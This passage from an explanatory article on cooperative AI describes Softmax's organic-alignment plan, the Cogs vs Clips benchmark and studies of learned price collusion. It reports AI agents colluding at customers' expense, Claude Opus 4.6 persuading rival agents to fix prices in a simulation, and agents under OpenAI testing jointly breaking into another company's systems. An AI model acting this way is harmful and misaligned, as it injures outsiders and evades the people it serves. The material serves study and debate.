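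Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which developers train a system to follow written rules or carry out a person's intent. Softmax argues that such control fails when the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the system gets smarter, so control becomes less reliable as AI becomes more capable. It expects organic alignment to improve with ability, because a smarter agent is better at working out its place in a group.

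Softmax plans to train agents in simple game worlds until small groups of them align with each other. Each group would then act as one larger agent, and these larger agents would form the training environment for the next stage, up to a scale where agents could join groups with humans. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, an interview from late 2025, Shear compares this with how developers train language models on text of every kind before fine-tuning them for a task. Softmax likewise wants to train agents on every kind of social situation, including making teams, breaking them up and changing the rules. Shear calls the result a "surrogate model for alignment".

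In the Softmax essay *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) makes a similar comparison with programming. Language models had read a great deal of code, but they became much better programmers once developers trained them on tasks with checkable answers. Agarwal expects that reading about trust and bargaining will not be enough to teach models to cooperate either, and proposes training agents in environments where they have to keep cooperating despite incentives to cheat.

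All this depends on social skills carrying over from simple games to very different settings. The hide-and-seek agents are a discouraging precedent, because their fort building did not help them in the Shelter Construction test. Softmax would answer that those agents practised only one game.

### The rules of Cogs vs Clips

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* presents a planned series of games that test how well agents work with others, the first of which was Cogs vs Clips. A team of agents, the Cogs, lives on an asteroid and produces objects called hearts, while a swarm of machines, the Clips, takes over its facilities. The Cogs have to gather resources, manage their energy, operate machines together and win back what the Clips have taken. The team receives one collective score.

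Cogs can only move and show emotes, small pictures such as a heart. They cannot write messages, so an agent must guess from little evidence what a teammate is about to do and make its own plans easy to guess. Softmax wants agents to bring some conventions from training and form others during play, as the cooks had to in some OvercookedV2 kitchens.

The guide to Softmax's *CoGames* software package describes a later version of the game, in which the Cogs and the Clips fight over territory and the team earns a reward at every step in proportion to the territory it controls. Agents can be Miners, which collect resources; Aligners, which capture neutral junctions; Scramblers, which disrupt the enemy's junctions; or Scouts. Each capture uses one heart and one unit of influence. Miners need Aligners to take junctions, Aligners need the Miners' resources, and neither makes much progress until Scramblers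 have disrupted the enemy's junctions.

### Measuring a good teammate

Anyone could submit a policy, and Softmax then placed it in teams with policies by other people, which makes the benchmark another test with unfamiliar partners. New submissions began in a qualifying pool and moved to a competition pool if they scored above a threshold. The main measure was "value over replacement policy":

value = average score with the policy − average score of teams made up only of other policies in the pool

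If teams in a hypothetical example average 50 points without a newcomer and 56 with it, the newcomer's value is 6. A negative value means that teams do better without the newcomer.

This measure avoids two problems from earlier sections. A lazy agent may go unnoticed in a single match, but it lowers the average over many random teams. A secret handshake helps an agent less than it did in the Melting Pot contest, because an agent that refuses to help unfamiliar teammates lowers the score it shares with them.

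An agent that mines very fast and ignores everyone else can have a high value, so the measure does not separate teamwork from individual skill. The value also depends on the pool of submissions. If most are poor at mining, any competent miner looks like an excellent teammate.

The collective score gives the Cogs a common goal from the beginning. The game can therefore test how well agents pursue a shared goal, but not organic alignment's central claim that agents with different goals will come to share one. Softmax indirectly acknowledged this limit by planning later games in which agents would have to develop shared goals, and eventually shared values, themselves.

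### What Softmax has published

Softmax has published the game's rules and scoring method but apparently few findings. The package guide explains how to view the leaderboard but gives no scores. Softmax's *Essays and research* list, which runs to October 2026, contains essays but no paper reporting results from the game. Shear said in the interview that the company had made interesting progress but gave no figures. There is no good public evidence that agents trained on Cogs vs Clips became better teammates in other games, let alone better aligned with people.

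Softmax has retired the CoGames software in favour of a new platform, Coworld, according to the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software (*cogames*, 2026). The last release, from May 30, 2026, contains only a notice. Softmax moved some of the code elsewhere, but not the training commands or the Cogs vs Clips configuration, which relied on infrastructure that no longer exists.

Coworld is a set of online leagues where people enter their coding agents and anyone can publish a new game. Agents meet more varied opponents and partners, which fits Softmax's theory. The leagues also mix competition with cooperation, so a good league position may be weaker evidence of teamwork than the old measure was.

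### Pricing agents that learn not to undercut each other

A pricing agent's reward is usually the profit of the seller that runs it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained such agents against each other in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers choose their prices at the same moment in every round. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller 1 sells

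e^(4·(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4·(2 − p₁)) + e^(4·(2 − p₂)) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The 2 stands for the quality of the products, the 4 for how readily customers switch, and the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing.

Each agent is an independent Q-learner that chooses among 15 prices. It sees only the two prices from the previous round, so there are 225 possible states. The discount factor is 0.95. The agents choose at random at first and explore less over time. They cannot send messages, and neither is rewarded for the other's profit.

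Calvano and colleagues compare the agents' profits with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of both sellers would choose. The measure is

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Applying the formulas to a few prices gives:

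| Price that both charge | Profit of each per round | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0% |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 71% |
| 1.80 | 0.327 | 91% |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 100% |

The sellers are in a social dilemma. If both charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.60, its profit rises by 0.037 to 0.363, while the other's falls to 0.218. But if the cut leads both to charge the competitive price for just one round afterwards, the seller that started it loses 0.104, far more than it gained.

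The agents learned to avoid such cuts. With two sellers, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% over a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for one round, then let both agents act freely. The rival lowered its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices step by step, returning to near the old level after about half a dozen rounds. This resembles the punishment strategies from the repeated prisoner's dilemma but is milder.

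By the measures used so far, the agents did well: they cooperated, their collective return rose, and each served the company that deployed it. But these measures don't include the customers' losses. When two sellers both raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.80, they earn 0.21 more per round between them, while their customers lose 0.29 in consumer surplus, the usual economic measure of what customers gain from buying.

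### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Economists call high prices collusion only when sellers sustain them by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Some researchers doubt that the agents usually do this, because flawed learning can also leave prices high.

Suppose two agents cannot see past prices, so neither can punish the other for undercutting. Early in training, A tries a price of 1.60 while B happens to charge 1.47, and A earns only 0.21. Later both charge 1.80. A would now earn 0.36 by charging 1.60, but its estimate for that price is still low and it has almost stopped exploring. B is in the same position, so both keep charging 1.80. No threat keeps the price up, and an agent that explored a little more would undercut at once. The two robots that gave up on the large apple failed for a similar reason, but here the mistake benefits the agents.

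In Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), agents that traded stored electricity reached seemingly collusive results, which the researchers attribute to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in 2022 that the update rule also matters. Agents that learned only about the price they had just charged ended up with high prices, but prices came close to the competitive level when each agent also worked out what it would have earned at other prices.

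In their 2023 response, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, Calvano and colleagues agree that learners can arrive at high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They argue that the amount and type of exploration determine whether collusion is genuine or spurious. The forced price cut is good evidence that their 2020 agents had learned to punish. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained trading agents in a simulated financial market and found that collusion came from threats under some conditions and from shared learning errors under others.

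Although customers pay the same price either way, the distinction matters for the remedy because better exploration should remove the errors but might make punishment more reliable.

A separate objection is that learned collusion may depend on the agents' training partners. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired agents that had learned to collude with agents they had not trained with. Collusion broke down, and prices returned to the competitive level. Coordination often fails in cross-play tests, but here the failure benefits buyers at the sellers' expense.

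The training also takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price every hour would need more than 50 years to complete 500,000 rounds, so few sellers could let such agents learn in a live market. Field evidence suggests that pricing software can still affect profits. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that, in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both seemed to have adopted the software. They inferred adoption from changes in pricing patterns and could not see which algorithms the stations used.

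### Language models as sellers

The objection about speed doesn't apply to language models, because they start with some knowledge of pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in much the same two-seller market. Each agent read the recent history of prices and profits, wrote notes for later rounds, and set a price. The researchers did not train the models any further or tell them to collude, but within 300 rounds prices were well above the competitive level.

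The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the researchers reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The researchers attribute the high prices partly to worries about starting a price war, which appeared in the agents' notes. Since the models had not learned in this market, their restraint must come largely from what they had read or from earlier training.

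In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used language models as the sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Some models colluded more readily than others, and pressure from supervisors also changed how much they colluded.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that identical agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had access to different data. Adding sellers or pairing a language model with a Q-learner also weakened collusion. Differences in model size did not, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Real competitors usually differ in several ways, so experiments with identical agents probably overstate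 the risk of collusion.

In the other result, the models cooperated through open agreement instead of silent restraint. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had several models run competing vending machines and told them to make as much money as possible. It reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals and persuaded them to charge the same prices. This is an anecdote from a simulation, but a human manager who did the same would be breaking the law in many countries.

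### Would the shared goals include people?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues treat cooperation as a set of skills: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. They want researchers to improve these skills, but warn that a group can also use them to exclude others or to collude, and that an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat. On this view, the pricing agents show ordinary cooperative skill, used at the expense of people outside the group.

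In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more serious case from July, in which agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into another company's systems. i24NEWS (2026) quotes the sociologist Or Rubin, who offers three hypotheses for why the agents were willing to help each other: multi-agent training, a trained tendency to agree, and the many examples of solidarity in human writing.

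Critics of Softmax worry that AIs which align with each other could come to see humans as a burden on the group rather than part of it. They also ask whether agents would adopt cooperative values or only act cooperatively while it benefits them. The pricing agents clearly do the latter, since they avoid undercutting a rival only because it would retaliate. Customers can do little to retaliate except buy less. Some agents trained in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games also exploited partners that did not retaliate. Agents that learn from their own rewards seem to cooperate mainly with those who can reward or punish them.

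Shear has answered several of these objections. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a Complex Systems interview recorded in 2025, the host, Patrick McKenzie, raises cancer, in which a cell spreads at the body's expense. Shear replies that cancer is rare mainly because most cells in some sense care about the whole and so keep to their role, just as most people do not want to be criminals. In his view, immune systems and police are there to catch the exceptions.

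His answer on outsiders is that an organically aligned AI would understand itself as part of humanity and want to remain so. Because it would depend on that larger group, it would want the group to flourish. He also points out that alignment is always with someone in particular. This fits the market case, where each pricing agent is aligned with its seller and not with the customers.

This answer is a reasonable definition of success, but it does not explain why training in teams of agents would produce an AI that counts people as members. The argument from dependence is also weakest for very capable AI, the case that matters most, because such an AI might not need people. The biological examples do not settle the question either, because cooperation within a group can harm those outside it. For example, the close cooperation of a wolf's cells makes the wolf better at killing sheep.

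Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, agrees with Shear in the Cognitive Revolution interview that nobody should fix a list of values for all time. He compares the alternative to liberal democracy, where people with different values argue and coexist. But he thinks even a very intelligent AI can remain a tool, and asks what organic alignment would look like in an actual system. Shear replies that a powerful tool is dangerous even when it obeys, because people's wishes are not always wise, whereas a being that cares can refuse a terrible request.

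Shear also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accepts that an AI that truly cared about people would be safe but thinks Softmax has no chance of building one. Shear disagrees but concedes that Yudkowsky "actually could be right". Agarwal similarly concedes that in a world of many cooperating agents, the agents might get better at defecting and hiding their motives faster than anyone could respond, and groups of them might settle into patterns that are hard to steer.

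Softmax's plan for the benchmark included human participants. If people joined the Cogs and shared their score, the game would test whether agents can work with humans, much as the Overcooked studies did, but not how agents treat people who get nothing from the score. To test that, the game would need a group like the customers in the simulated market, whom the team could exploit for extra points, and a separate count of what that group loses.
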